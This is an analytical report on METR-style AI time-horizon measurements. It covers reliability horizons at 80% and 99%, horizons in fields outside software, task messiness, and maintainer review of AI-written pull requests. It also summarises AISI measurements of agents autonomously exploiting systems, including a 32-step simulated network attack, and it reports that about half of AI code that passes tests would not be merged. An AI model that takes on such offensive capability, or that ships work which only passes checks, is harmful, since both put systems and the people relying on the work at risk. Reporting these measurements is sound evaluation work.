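An agent that fails half the time is a poor choice for long unsupervised work, because someone has to check every result, and checking twelve hours of work can take a long time. The problem is worse when jobs depend on each other. If an agent does ten dependent jobs in a row and can't repair a failure, a success rate of 50% per job gives it a 0.1% chance of completing all ten. The chance is 11% at a success rate of 80%, and 90% at 99%. Horizons at high success rates therefore matter more than the 50% horizon for anyone who expects agents to work alone for long periods.

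### Why METR reports the 50% horizon

METR can estimate the 50% horizon more precisely than any other. On a logistic curve, success changes fastest with task length around 50% success, so an error in the measured success rate moves the horizon least there. If the steepness b is 1 and the measured success rate is one percentage point too low, the 50% horizon comes out 4% too short and the 80% horizon 6% too short, but the 99% horizon comes out half as long as it should.

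METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. It would need many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. A few broken tasks could also distort the result. Even if tasks were independent, METR would need about 400 of similar length to measure a 99% success rate with a standard error of half a percentage point. TH1.1 has 228 tasks of all lengths.

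A 50% success rate can be good enough when failures are easy to spot, because the user can run the agent again. But GPT-5 failed every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, so unlimited reruns would raise its success rate across all tasks near its horizon only from about a half to about two thirds.

### From 50% to 80% and 99%

The horizon at any success rate p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/b). At 80%, the bracket is 1/4, so the 80% horizon is the 50% horizon divided by 4^(1/b):

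t₈₀ = h / 4^(1/b)

At 99%, the bracket is 1/99, so the divisor is 99^(1/b).

These divisors come from the odds, the number of successes per failure. An agent at 50% has one success per failure, and an agent at 80% has four. If b is 1, the odds are inversely proportional to task length, so they quadruple when a task is a quarter as long. With a flatter curve, the odds rise more slowly as tasks get shorter, so the task has to be shorter still. The table shows the results for an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours.

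| Success rate | Divisor, b = 1 | Horizon, b = 1 | Divisor, b = 0.6 | Horizon, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 12 hours | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80% | 4 | 3 hours | 10 | 71 minutes |
| 90% | 9 | 80 minutes | 39 | 19 minutes |
| 98% | 49 | 15 minutes | 660 | 1 minute |
| 99% | 99 | 7 minutes | 2,100 | 20 seconds |

Taking logarithms of the 80% formula gives log₂ t₈₀ = log₂ h − 2/b. If b is the same for every model, the 80% line on METR's logarithmic chart runs parallel to the 50% line, 2/b doublings below it. The two horizons then have the same doubling time, but the gap between them in hours keeps growing. With b = 1, an agent with a one-hour 50% horizon has a 15-minute 80% horizon, a gap of 45 minutes. Four doublings later, the horizons are 16 hours and four hours, a gap of 12 hours. Witkin stresses this difference in scale, although he accepts that METR's 80% figures improve at a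 similar rate.

The 80% horizon also follows the same trend as the 50% horizon, but later. If horizons double every four months, the 80% horizon reaches today's 50% horizon in eight months with b = 1 and in about 13 months with b = 0.6. The 99% horizon would take a little over two years or nearly four, respectively. These delays are long, but requiring higher reliability only postpones the trend unless the success curves flatten over time.

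### Has the gap narrowed?

METR says that the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. The relationship between the two horizons is less regular for individual models. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 come from METR's original task set, as quoted by tdo (2025) in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform*. The 80% figure for Claude Mythos Preview is a reading of METR's chart in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 follows from a test in METR's March note on modelling assumptions.

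| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Implied b | Task set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.0 | TH1 |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 4.6 | 0.9 | TH1 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.8 | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.6 | TH1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | Just over 1 h | About 10 | About 0.6 | TH1.1, corrected |
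| Claude Mythos Preview | About 16 h | About 4 h | About 4 | About 1.0 | TH1.1, corrected |

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons widened during 2025. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months apart, the 50% horizon grew almost fivefold while the 80% horizon didn't quite double. Progress that year therefore looked slow on the 80% measure alone. When GPT-5 came out with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader in tdo's thread took this as strong evidence against *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, because one of its curves showed four hours by the end of 2025. The 80% horizon didn't reach four hours that year, but Claude Mythos Preview reached about four hours in the first months of 2026.

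With Claude Mythos Preview, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon seems to be back where it started, at about four, because both horizons have grown about sixteenfold since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, so the model's 50% horizon could be well above 16 hours and the true ratio well above four. The 80% horizon is probably better measured, because TH1.1 has more tasks of that length.

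The ratios in the middle of the table are uncertain too. On TH1, METR put the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4.4 times the estimate. That alone could raise its ratio from about 11 to almost 50.

### How firm are the 80% horizons?

METR's March note, by Barry, suggests that METR's method makes the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons look too wide. That month METR fixed a mistake that had flattened every curve, which generally lowered 80% horizons. All four TH1 pairs in the table predate the correction. On the same task set, Zhao estimates the slope b for GPT-5 at about 1.1 instead of 0.8, which would put its 80% horizon at about 39 minutes instead of 25. The correction may explain part of that difference.

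Occasional slips on very short tasks also flatten the corrected curve. When Barry removed them from Claude Opus 4.6's record, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, and its 50% horizon fell to nine hours. The slips had therefore raised the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon from about 4 to about 10.

Barry tried several curves that cope better with these slips. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that even a trivial task carries some risk of failure, as it does for people. Another replaces the logistic with a curve that approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly. Reasonable alternatives raised recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and cut their 50% horizons by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.6 at once, its 50% horizon would be about eight hours and its 80% horizon a little over two, a ratio of about three.

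Errors in the human times also lower the 80% horizon. Suppose an expert lists a task at 30 minutes when it would take a person four hours. An agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task, which lowers its success rate on short tasks, where it should be highest. A short task mistaken for a long one affects the 80% estimate less. Barry thinks correcting for these errors would raise 80% horizons by perhaps 20%, though the increase could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

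When Barry left out the publicly available tasks, by contrast, 80% horizons changed more than 50% horizons did, and many recent models did somewhat worse. Developers may have trained on material similar to those tasks, or the tasks may happen to suit recent models.

The ratio may not differ between models. Curves with one shared steepness predicted best in Barry's tests, and Nguyen and Fithian found that they beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy. With a shared b, the divisor 4^(1/b), and therefore the ratio, is the same for every model. Most of the variation in the table could then be noise from fitting each model separately.

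The shape of Nguyen and Fithian's curves could also explain a change in the ratio. The first four 80% horizons in the table lie between two and 30 minutes, where the curves are flat and a small change in success moves the 80% point a long way. Once a model's 80% horizon is past 30 minutes, the ratio should stabilize even if the way the model works doesn't change.

### Which 80%?

For agents, passing 80% of the tasks at a given length is very different from passing a particular task on 80% of attempts, and an 80% success rate can mean either.

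Moss (2026), whose work Zhao summarizes, fitted a model in which a task can be harder or easier than its human time predicts. An agent's success on a typical four-hour task then differs from its average success over all four-hour tasks. The 80% horizon changes by about a factor of ten depending on which measure is used. The average must give the shorter horizon, because a few unusually hard tasks can bring it below 80% even when the agent nearly always succeeds at a typical one. The shorter figure suits a company that gives agents whatever work comes in, and the longer one suits a company that knows its tasks are of typical difficulty for their length.

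Merlet Echavarría (2026) measured consistency directly by estimating the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time. On average across models, the ordinary horizon was 2.33 times as long as this one on TH1 and 2.39 times as long on TH1.1. Merlet Echavarría interprets the difference as a reliability gap.

The gap is much smaller than it would be if each run were a matter of luck. If all tasks of a given length had the same chance of success and runs were independent, an agent would succeed four times in a row half the time only at lengths where it succeeds on 84% of single runs. The horizon would then be about five times shorter with b = 1 and 16 times shorter with b = 0.6. The actual factor is under 2.5 because agents tend to pass a task on every run or fail it on every run. An agent can therefore be quite dependable on tasks it has already completed several times, even if its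 average success rate for tasks of that length is 50%.

### Epoch AI's ten-minute question

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, gave the reliability problem as one reason AI had automated so little work. Its essay *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) came out when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the longest horizon on METR's chart, about an hour. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them. The essay also cites the narrow range of METR's tasks and the difficulty of separating real tasks from the work around them.

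The reliability argument starts from the drop in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon from one hour at 50% success to about 15 minutes at 80%. Epoch AI suggests that real tasks often need success rates of 95% or more, with self-driving cars as the classic example. Extending the logistic curve to 99% divides the one-hour horizon by about 100, to less than a minute. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive and admits it is unclear what success rate most work requires, which weakens the argument.

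One objection to holding agents to 99% is that people fail too. METR's human testers succeeded on almost all four-second tasks but only about half of the one-hour tasks. Epoch AI replies that many of the human failures came from causes that don't apply to models, such as lacking expertise or giving up out of boredom. METR's payment scheme also rewarded testers for guessing quickly or quitting early to move on to tasks with better expected pay. This reply is fair for METR's testers, but it doesn't show how often professionals fail at their own jobs, which is the rate an employer would compare agents against.

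METR expects the true 99% horizon to follow a trend similar to the 50% and 80% trends, because those two are so similar. Epoch AI's calculation puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes when the 50% horizon is 16 hours, and at 36 seconds when it is one hour. But the calculation doesn't hold if agents occasionally fail even trivial tasks. If they fail 0.5% of attempts whatever the task, the 99% horizon is half as long with b = 1. If they fail slightly more than 1%, they can't reach 99% on tasks of any length, so there is no 99% horizon. That failure rate could persist while the 50% horizon keeps doubling, so the similarity of the 50% and 80% trends is weak evidence about 99%.

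### What a changing ratio says about coherence

Better coherence should help most on long tasks, where there is more to keep track of. Under the formula, improvement concentrated on long tasks flattens the curve and widens the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons. A narrowing gap therefore probably isn't a sign of better coherence, even if the agent has become more reliable.

For example, a hypothetical agent might pass 80% of one-hour tasks and 50% of four-hour tasks. One improved version might make fewer mistakes on short tasks, and another might do better mainly on long ones.

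| Agent | Success at 1 hour | Success at 4 hours | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 50% | 4 h | 1 h | 4 |
| Fewer slips on short tasks | 90% | 55% | 4 h 36 min | 1 h 45 min | 2.6 |
| Better on long tasks | 82% | 65% | 10 h 25 min | 1 h 13 min | 8.5 |

The agent that improved on long tasks has the wider ratio. By this reasoning, the widening during 2025 is at least as consistent with better coherence as the apparent narrowing in 2026 is. But it is equally consistent with other explanations, including new skills that only the long tasks need. For example, much of Claude Opus 4.6's long 50% horizon came from a handful of machine-learning projects.

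The 80% horizon is more informative than the ratio because it limits how large the coherence gap can be: an agent can't fail more tasks through incoherence than it fails in total. With a horizon of one hour and b = 1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would fail about 80% of four-hour tasks, so its coherence gap on them could have been up to 80 percentage points. If Claude Mythos Preview passes 80% of four-hour tasks, its gap on them is at most 20 points. The actual gap may have shrunk far less than this limit, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet may have failed most of those tasks for lack of skill. The 20-point limit also applies only to self-contained four-hour tasks like those in METR's suite.

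## Does the growth hold outside software?

Almost all the horizons discussed so far come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. This work suits AI agents unusually well because a program can often check the answer. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, which share this advantage. Reinforcement learning works less well when nobody can define success precisely or when results take a long time to come in, as when deciding which research to pursue next. Kwa sees no easy way around the problem. In his January note for METR, he points out that scorable tasks will overstate real-world performance unless they are more realistic than those AI companies build for training.

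Remembering a goal and catching mistakes help in any long job, so if agents are becoming more coherent in general, their horizons should grow in other fields too. Horizons in those fields should grow much more slowly than in software if agents are mainly getting better at coding.

### Horizons from existing benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether the same growth appears in other fields. METR used nine existing benchmarks, including science questions, contest mathematics and desktop tasks, and ran no new experiments. For each benchmark, it could estimate how long people take and find published scores for many leading models.

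METR's usual method requires a pass or fail result for every task, but most benchmarks publish only one overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both the horizon h and the steepness b. In those cases METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite, which is about 0.87 in the formula used here (METR gives it as 0.6 because it counts task length in doublings). It then searched for the h at which the curve, averaged over the estimated lengths of all the tasks, matched the published score. On METR's own suite, this method gave horizons within a factor of two of the original ones, and usually within 25%.

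Horizons were 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming and METR's own tasks, and they doubled every two to six months. Horizons for computer use, in which an agent operates websites and desktop programs, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. A fiftyfold difference is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling the length of its trips without human intervention about every 20 months. METR found no field in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

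### What the conversion assumes

The conversion depends on how long the tasks take people, and many of those times are rough. Kwa estimated the times for one set of mathematics questions by answering 28 of them himself, 24 correctly. For programming puzzles, he used the times he remembered from practicing for job interviews.

The estimated horizon also depends on how steeply success is assumed to fall as tasks get longer, and this assumption matters more the further a score is from 50%. For the first version of OSWorld, a benchmark of simple desktop tasks, Epoch AI puts the median human time at about 112 seconds and the best AI score in early 2025 at a little over 40%. If every task took exactly 112 seconds, a 40% score would mean a horizon of 70 seconds with METR's steepness and 57 seconds with a flatter slope (b = 0.6). A 90% score would mean 24 minutes with METR's steepness and 73 minutes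 with the flatter slope.

Most importantly, the conversion assumes that tasks get harder for AI as they take people longer, but difficulty hardly rises with length in video benchmarks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would put its 50% horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. METR rejected this horizon as meaningless because it suspects that questions about long videos take about as many steps to answer as questions about short ones.

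### A job's price and a cup of coffee

SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of freelance software jobs with known prices, is an exception within software. A job's price should roughly follow the hours of work involved, yet the success rate of OpenAI's o1 showed no significant relationship with price. METR was surprised, because the jobs seem to need much the same skills as its own tasks, and Kwa wrote in January that he still didn't know the reason.

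Prices may also reflect urgency or how few people want the job, neither of which makes the work harder. Or prices may track hours, and o1 may have done about as well on long jobs as on short ones. In that case, its failures did not come mainly from losing track of long work. METR recommends reporting the share of the money an agent earns on SWE-Lancer instead of trying to estimate a time horizon.

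Horizons can be much shorter for physical tasks than for software. The forum post *Can Claude teach me to make coffee* describes a person sending Claude Sonnet 4.5 photographs of a flat and following its instructions for making coffee. A reader counted three mistakes that the model could not have recovered from without help, and guessed that an experienced person would need about seven minutes for the task. That is one failure every 2.3 minutes of human time. If the chance of failure is constant over the task, the 50% horizon is 2.3 × ln 2, or 1.6 minutes, with an interval from 33 seconds to eight minutes. Leading models of the time had software horizons of two hours or more.

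This is a single run in a single kitchen. A reader who later repeated the test with GPT-5.5 did much better, getting coffee in six minutes with one plausible mistake. Another found that Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 both failed badly. Several readers blamed Claude's vision, which suggests a missing skill, but the reader who tested the two newer Claude models thought their vision had improved and their reasoning had not. One of those models identified the wrong button as the power switch, then suggested reporting the espresso machine as broken.

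Anthropic's tests of models controlling robots also found both kinds of weakness. Newer models were better at reaching and grasping objects, but when they controlled movements at a low level, they completed whole manipulation tasks at most 5.5% of the time. They also failed at tasks that required remembering a space reliably or carrying out a long plan without feedback.

In his note, Kwa concludes that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude and that a horizon is the wrong measure for some sets of tasks. He still stands by the long-run growth rate for software and research tasks, but he does not claim that an agent's software horizon predicts the length of the jobs it can do in other fields.

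### Cybersecurity

*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in May 2026, tracks agents that find and exploit weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. With each run limited to only 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

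In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024, and this stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over the same period, so horizons in the two fields have grown at nearly the same rate.

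Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either cyber trend predicted. AISI says it can't yet tell whether this is an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. AISI's tasks are too easy to measure these models well. Only six take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every run. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. The newest figures therefore depend partly on how much an agent can do with a limited number of tokens.

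Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, ran a separate study with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the study found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024. The study also put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about three hours, a quarter of METR's estimate from its own tasks. The study's budget of two million tokens probably accounts for some of the difference.

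AISI's simulated attacks on company networks bear more directly on coherence. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts. If any failed step ended the attack, an agent would need a 98.4% success rate on each step to finish that often. An agent that can retry failed steps can manage with a lower success rate, but it still has to keep a long plan in order. The networks had no active defenders, and AISI gave the agent its first foothold.

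Cybersecurity results are only weak evidence against the objection about software, though, because cybersecurity is one of METR's own three fields and a program can usually check whether an attack worked.

### Computer use

Computer use is further from METR's tasks, and agents have improved quickly at it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of OSWorld. XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, has since published a much harder benchmark, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to file an expense claim by following a guide, gathering receipts from email and a bank account, and responding to a message that arrives while it works.

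XLANG Lab scores each task in two ways. The full-completion score counts only tasks on which the agent meets every checkpoint, of which there are about 27 on average. The partial score gives credit for each checkpoint met. With up to 500 steps per task, Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of tasks and had a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% and had a partial score of 49.5%. (Scores on a later release can't be compared directly with these. *RSIAgent* (2026), for example, covers only the 82 tasks that run offline.)

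A large difference between an agent's partial score and the share of tasks it completes does not by itself show poor coherence. If an agent met each of 27 checkpoints 95% of the time, independently of the others, its partial score would be 95% but it would complete only 25% of tasks.

The table converts the OSWorld scores into 50% horizons, assuming for simplicity that every task takes the median time. These are rough calculations, not published horizons.

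| Benchmark and score | Median human time | Horizon, b = 0.87 | Horizon, b = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First OSWorld, best system in early 2025 (40%) | 112 seconds | 70 seconds | 57 seconds |
| OSWorld-Verified, Claude Opus 4.8 (83.5%) | About 112 seconds | 12 minutes | 28 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8, full completion (20.6%) | 1.6 hours | 20 minutes | 10 minutes |
| OSWorld 2.0, Claude Opus 4.8, partial score (54.8%) | 1.6 hours | 2 hours | 2 h 12 min |

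The full-completion score is the right one to compare with METR's horizons because both count a task as passed or failed. By that measure, the horizon for computer use has grown from about one minute to between 10 and 28 minutes, or three to five doublings in a little over a year, which is about as fast as software. But Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model in the same series, has a software horizon of about 12 hours, 25 to 70 times as long. So the gap in level that METR found in 2025 has not clearly closed. Treating the partial score as a success rate would hide most of that gap.

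Success also falls as workflows get longer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the workflows that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models XLANG Lab compared completed a workflow that takes a person more than 163 minutes.

XLANG Lab attributes the failures largely to what this report calls a coherence gap. Agents could click, type and write code, but they forgot stated constraints, missed messages that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped final checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from or repairing errors. The behavior analysis uses one run per model, and XLANG Lab treats it as descriptive. Agents also failed more than three quarters of even the shortest workflows, so length can't be the only problem.

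### A shared ability or separate skills

In METR's study, task horizons and their growth rates varied widely between fields, and self-driving improved far more slowly than the rest. But horizons for computer use grew about as fast as those for software, from a much lower level. This could happen if the same improvement helps in both fields but each field has its own difficulties. The improvement could be in coherence, but it could also come from better reasoning, larger models or more training.

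Horizons for contest mathematics doubled about every three months in METR's study. An agent answers a contest question in one response, with no files to keep consistent and no plan to remember for days. It still has to keep a long chain of reasoning straight, but that is a small part of long-horizon coherence. Since horizons can double quickly on work that requires little long-horizon coherence, similar growth elsewhere is weak evidence that better coherence is the cause.

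The unequal levels are stronger evidence against a general gain in coherence. A model that could stay coherent through any 12-hour job would not fail a three-hour expense claim for lack of coherence. Either the agents lack skills that desktop work needs, such as reading a cluttered screen, or the coherence they show in software does not carry over. XLANG Lab's account of forgotten constraints favors the second explanation. In software work, error messages and tests reveal an agent's mistakes, whereas an expenses portal may accept a wrong claim without showing an error. Differences between kinds of work also appeared in the length experiments, where scores on document tasks barely fell as the tasks got longer.

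The similar growth in several fields may partly reflect which fields have benchmarks. METR notes that researchers may tend to build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, and that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on. METR's study has almost no data on the skills needed for management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

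## Do agents do as well on messy tasks and tasks that need judgement?

The newsletter Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks, like most benchmarks, are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify. Much of a programmer's work is messier. A colleague may ask for a feature without saying exactly what it should do, the right design may depend on a decision made years ago, and people may disagree about whether the result is good.

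A task is messy to the extent that it is open-ended, unclear, dependent on context or other people, or hard to check. Clear instructions and automatic tests help an agent keep to its goal and catch its mistakes, so an agent that depends on them could have a long horizon on METR's tasks and still lose coherence on messier ones.

### Messier tasks, similar progress

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they expected to make real work harder than their own tasks, and to matter for AI agents. Some concern the goal, such as scoring rules that the instructions don't spell out. Others concern the surroundings, such as a situation that changes while the agent does nothing, an early mistake that can't be undone, or an opponent that exploits weak play. Two contractors and a researcher marked which of these properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score, from 0 to 16,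 is the number of properties marked.

The tasks' average messiness score was 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

They then compared agents' success on each HCAST task with the success that its length predicted. Each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1%, and messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that length left unexplained (R² = 0.251). The paper defines the shortfall from predicted success both as a difference between two success rates and as a share of the predicted rate, so 8.1% could mean percentage points or a proportion. If length predicts 50% success, three extra points of messiness would bring it down to about 26% on the first reading or 38% on the second. This linear trend can't be extended to writing a research paper, because nine extra points would take a 50% success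 rate below zero if the penalty is in percentage points.

Agents improved about as fast on the messier half of the task suite as on the cleaner half. On tasks that take people less than an hour, success rates in both halves rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025. Kwa and colleagues found no plateau in the messier half.

For the trend, the similar gains on messier and tidier tasks matter more than the lower scores on messier ones. Kwa and colleagues give the example of o1, whose 39-minute horizon was about eight doublings short of a month of work. At 218 days per doubling, agents would reach a month in 4.8 years. If messiness halved every horizon, they would need one more doubling, which would add about 0.6 years. If messiness instead made horizons double half as fast, it would add 4.8 years. The similar gains also count against the idea that agents improved only at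 tidy work, because the gap in scores would then have widened.

But no task scored above 8, so the result only compares fairly clean tasks with moderately messy ones, and very few of the short tasks were messy. Horizons also may not grow equally even when success rates rise by the same number of percentage points. Going from 10% to 50% multiplies the odds of success by nine, while going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. And Kwa and colleagues chose the messiness properties partly because they seemed to make tasks harder for the models of the time, so messiness may affect later models differently.

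One small experiment shows how hard it is to predict what will trouble an agent. In an HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of research papers. Kwa and colleagues gave the files and folders meaningless names and no longer said which report held the answer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for "AR report", found nothing because the document used the name "ARA report", and guessed. Without that phrase to search for, it looked more widely.

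### Code that passes the tests

All of METR's original tasks use automatic scoring, in which a program decides whether the agent has succeeded. In holistic scoring, a person judges whether the work is usable. METR compared the two on pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. The codebase's maintainers review each one and decide whether to merge it.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent couldn't see the original programmer's tests, and its solutions passed them 38% of the time (±19 percentage points), about what its one-hour horizon would suggest. METR staff reviewed one solution for each of 15 issues, and none could be merged without further work. The table shows how often each kind of problem appeared.

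| Problem | 11 solutions that failed the tests | 4 solutions that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests written | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

Every solution had at least three of the five problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a solution that passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. The estimate is rough, and METR's reviewers were not the projects' maintainers. Both projects set high standards for documentation and tests, and METR used a basic scaffold, so an agent might do better on other projects or with a better scaffold.

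METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses in a larger study. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI solutions to issues in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real programming problems, and 47 of the original human solutions, without knowing who or what had written each one. The projects had merged all 47 human solutions, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests, with a standard error of 2.7. Roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests would not have been merged.

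The gap is large when METR converts it into horizons.

| Model | 50% horizon, scored by tests | 50% horizon, scored by maintainers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

These horizons are not comparable with those on METR's chart, because the tasks differ and METR had to extrapolate from mostly short ones. The ratio between the columns is more useful. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 it is about six, or between two and three doublings. At four months per doubling, that is less than a year of growth.

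The study gives only weak evidence on whether maintainers' verdicts improve more slowly than test scores. The acceptance rate rose more slowly than the test pass rate, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR kept only models that were the best available when released, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, the acceptance rate rose faster than the pass rate.

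The kinds of failure did change, and agents seem to have learned to make code work before they learned to make it fit the project. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many solutions went from failing the tests to passing them with poor code quality. Between Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main improvement was in code quality.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI explains in a review of coding benchmarks that programmers write a pull request's tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other solutions that work. This could have exaggerated METR's gap, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every solution that failed the tests. To check, METR gave the maintainers 31 failed solutions to 27 issues. The maintainers would accept a failed solution to only one of those issues.

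METR does not claim that agents can't pass review. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would revise the work after the maintainers' comments. The newest model in the study is also Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Whether the gap has lasted depends partly on training. Developers can train agents to write code that is readable and works if AI judges can reward readability as dependably as tests reward working code.

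### What outsiders don't know

Kwa and colleagues also used holistic scoring on five recent issues from their own code, which no model could have seen in training. Maintainers marked each solution as they would a colleague's pull request, from 0 (needs a fundamental rewrite) to 1 (ready to merge). Through this work, Kwa and colleagues also found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers.

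One issue was a crash caused by a missing folder. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81, and o1's attempts scored 0.875 on average. Another issue concerned how a statistical procedure weighted its data. A maintainer needed 20 minutes, while a contractor spent 113 minutes and scored 0.25. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 scored zero on every attempt. Overall, the models did worse than the maintainers' times would predict and about as well as the contractors' times would. This supports reading a horizon as the time a capable newcomer would need for the work.

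Judging the work took context too. Maintainers' marks for the same solutions correlated at 88% to 91%, but contractors' marks correlated at only 50% to 60%. The contractors knew how to program but didn't know what counted as a good solution in this project, and an agent working alone in an unfamiliar codebase has the same problem. Five issues are too few to establish how often this matters, but the experiment shows that missing context can be enough to make skilled people slow and sometimes wrong.

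### Designing evaluations and judging arguments

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tests judgement more directly, with tasks chosen for their relevance to automating AI research. According to Newsroom America, one task asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. METR employees considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. That task probably uses Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a dataset of rated arguments that METR (2026) used to test Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release.

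The same news article reports that newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This seems to contradict the verdict that none of the designs was useful. Both could be true if a design can meet METR's bar without being useful. For instance, it might be sound enough to run but not measure anything METR wants to know. The staff may also have given the harsher verdict on designs by earlier models. The article doesn't define the bar, so neither explanation is certain.

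Models improved at designing evaluations within a year. The speed of that improvement can't be compared with software, where horizons have doubled every few months, because verdicts like "clearly below" and "borderline above" can't be converted into human time. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

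### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin argues that METR's chart gives almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers. His objections concern the tasks, the chance that models had seen the answers, and the people who supplied the human completion times.

He starts with five differences that Kwa and colleagues list between their own tasks and real ones. A program scores every task, no task involves other agents, few tasks limit resources, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment seldom changes on its own. He then notes that no model passed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He thinks METR should have made that its main result, because those tasks are the most realistic.

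Kwa and colleagues' messiness ratings include all five differences, so their analysis partly answers him. Agents score lower on messier tasks, but they improved about as quickly on these as on cleaner ones. The 30% figure reflects both messiness and length, because messier tasks in the suite tend to be longer. Witkin is right, however, that we can infer little about agents' performance on messy work from the level of METR's horizons. Maintainers' reviews support him, as do the company data on research tasks in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Even METR's messiest tasks are less messy than a research paper, so agents may not be improving at similar rates on the work he cares about.

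Witkin next objects that the tasks may be contaminated, because about a third of the full HCAST collection has public solutions that models may have memorized. He could identify 35 of the 46 HCAST task families that METR used. Eleven of those had public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves were public. Memorized answers would raise scores unevenly and make the horizons hard to interpret.

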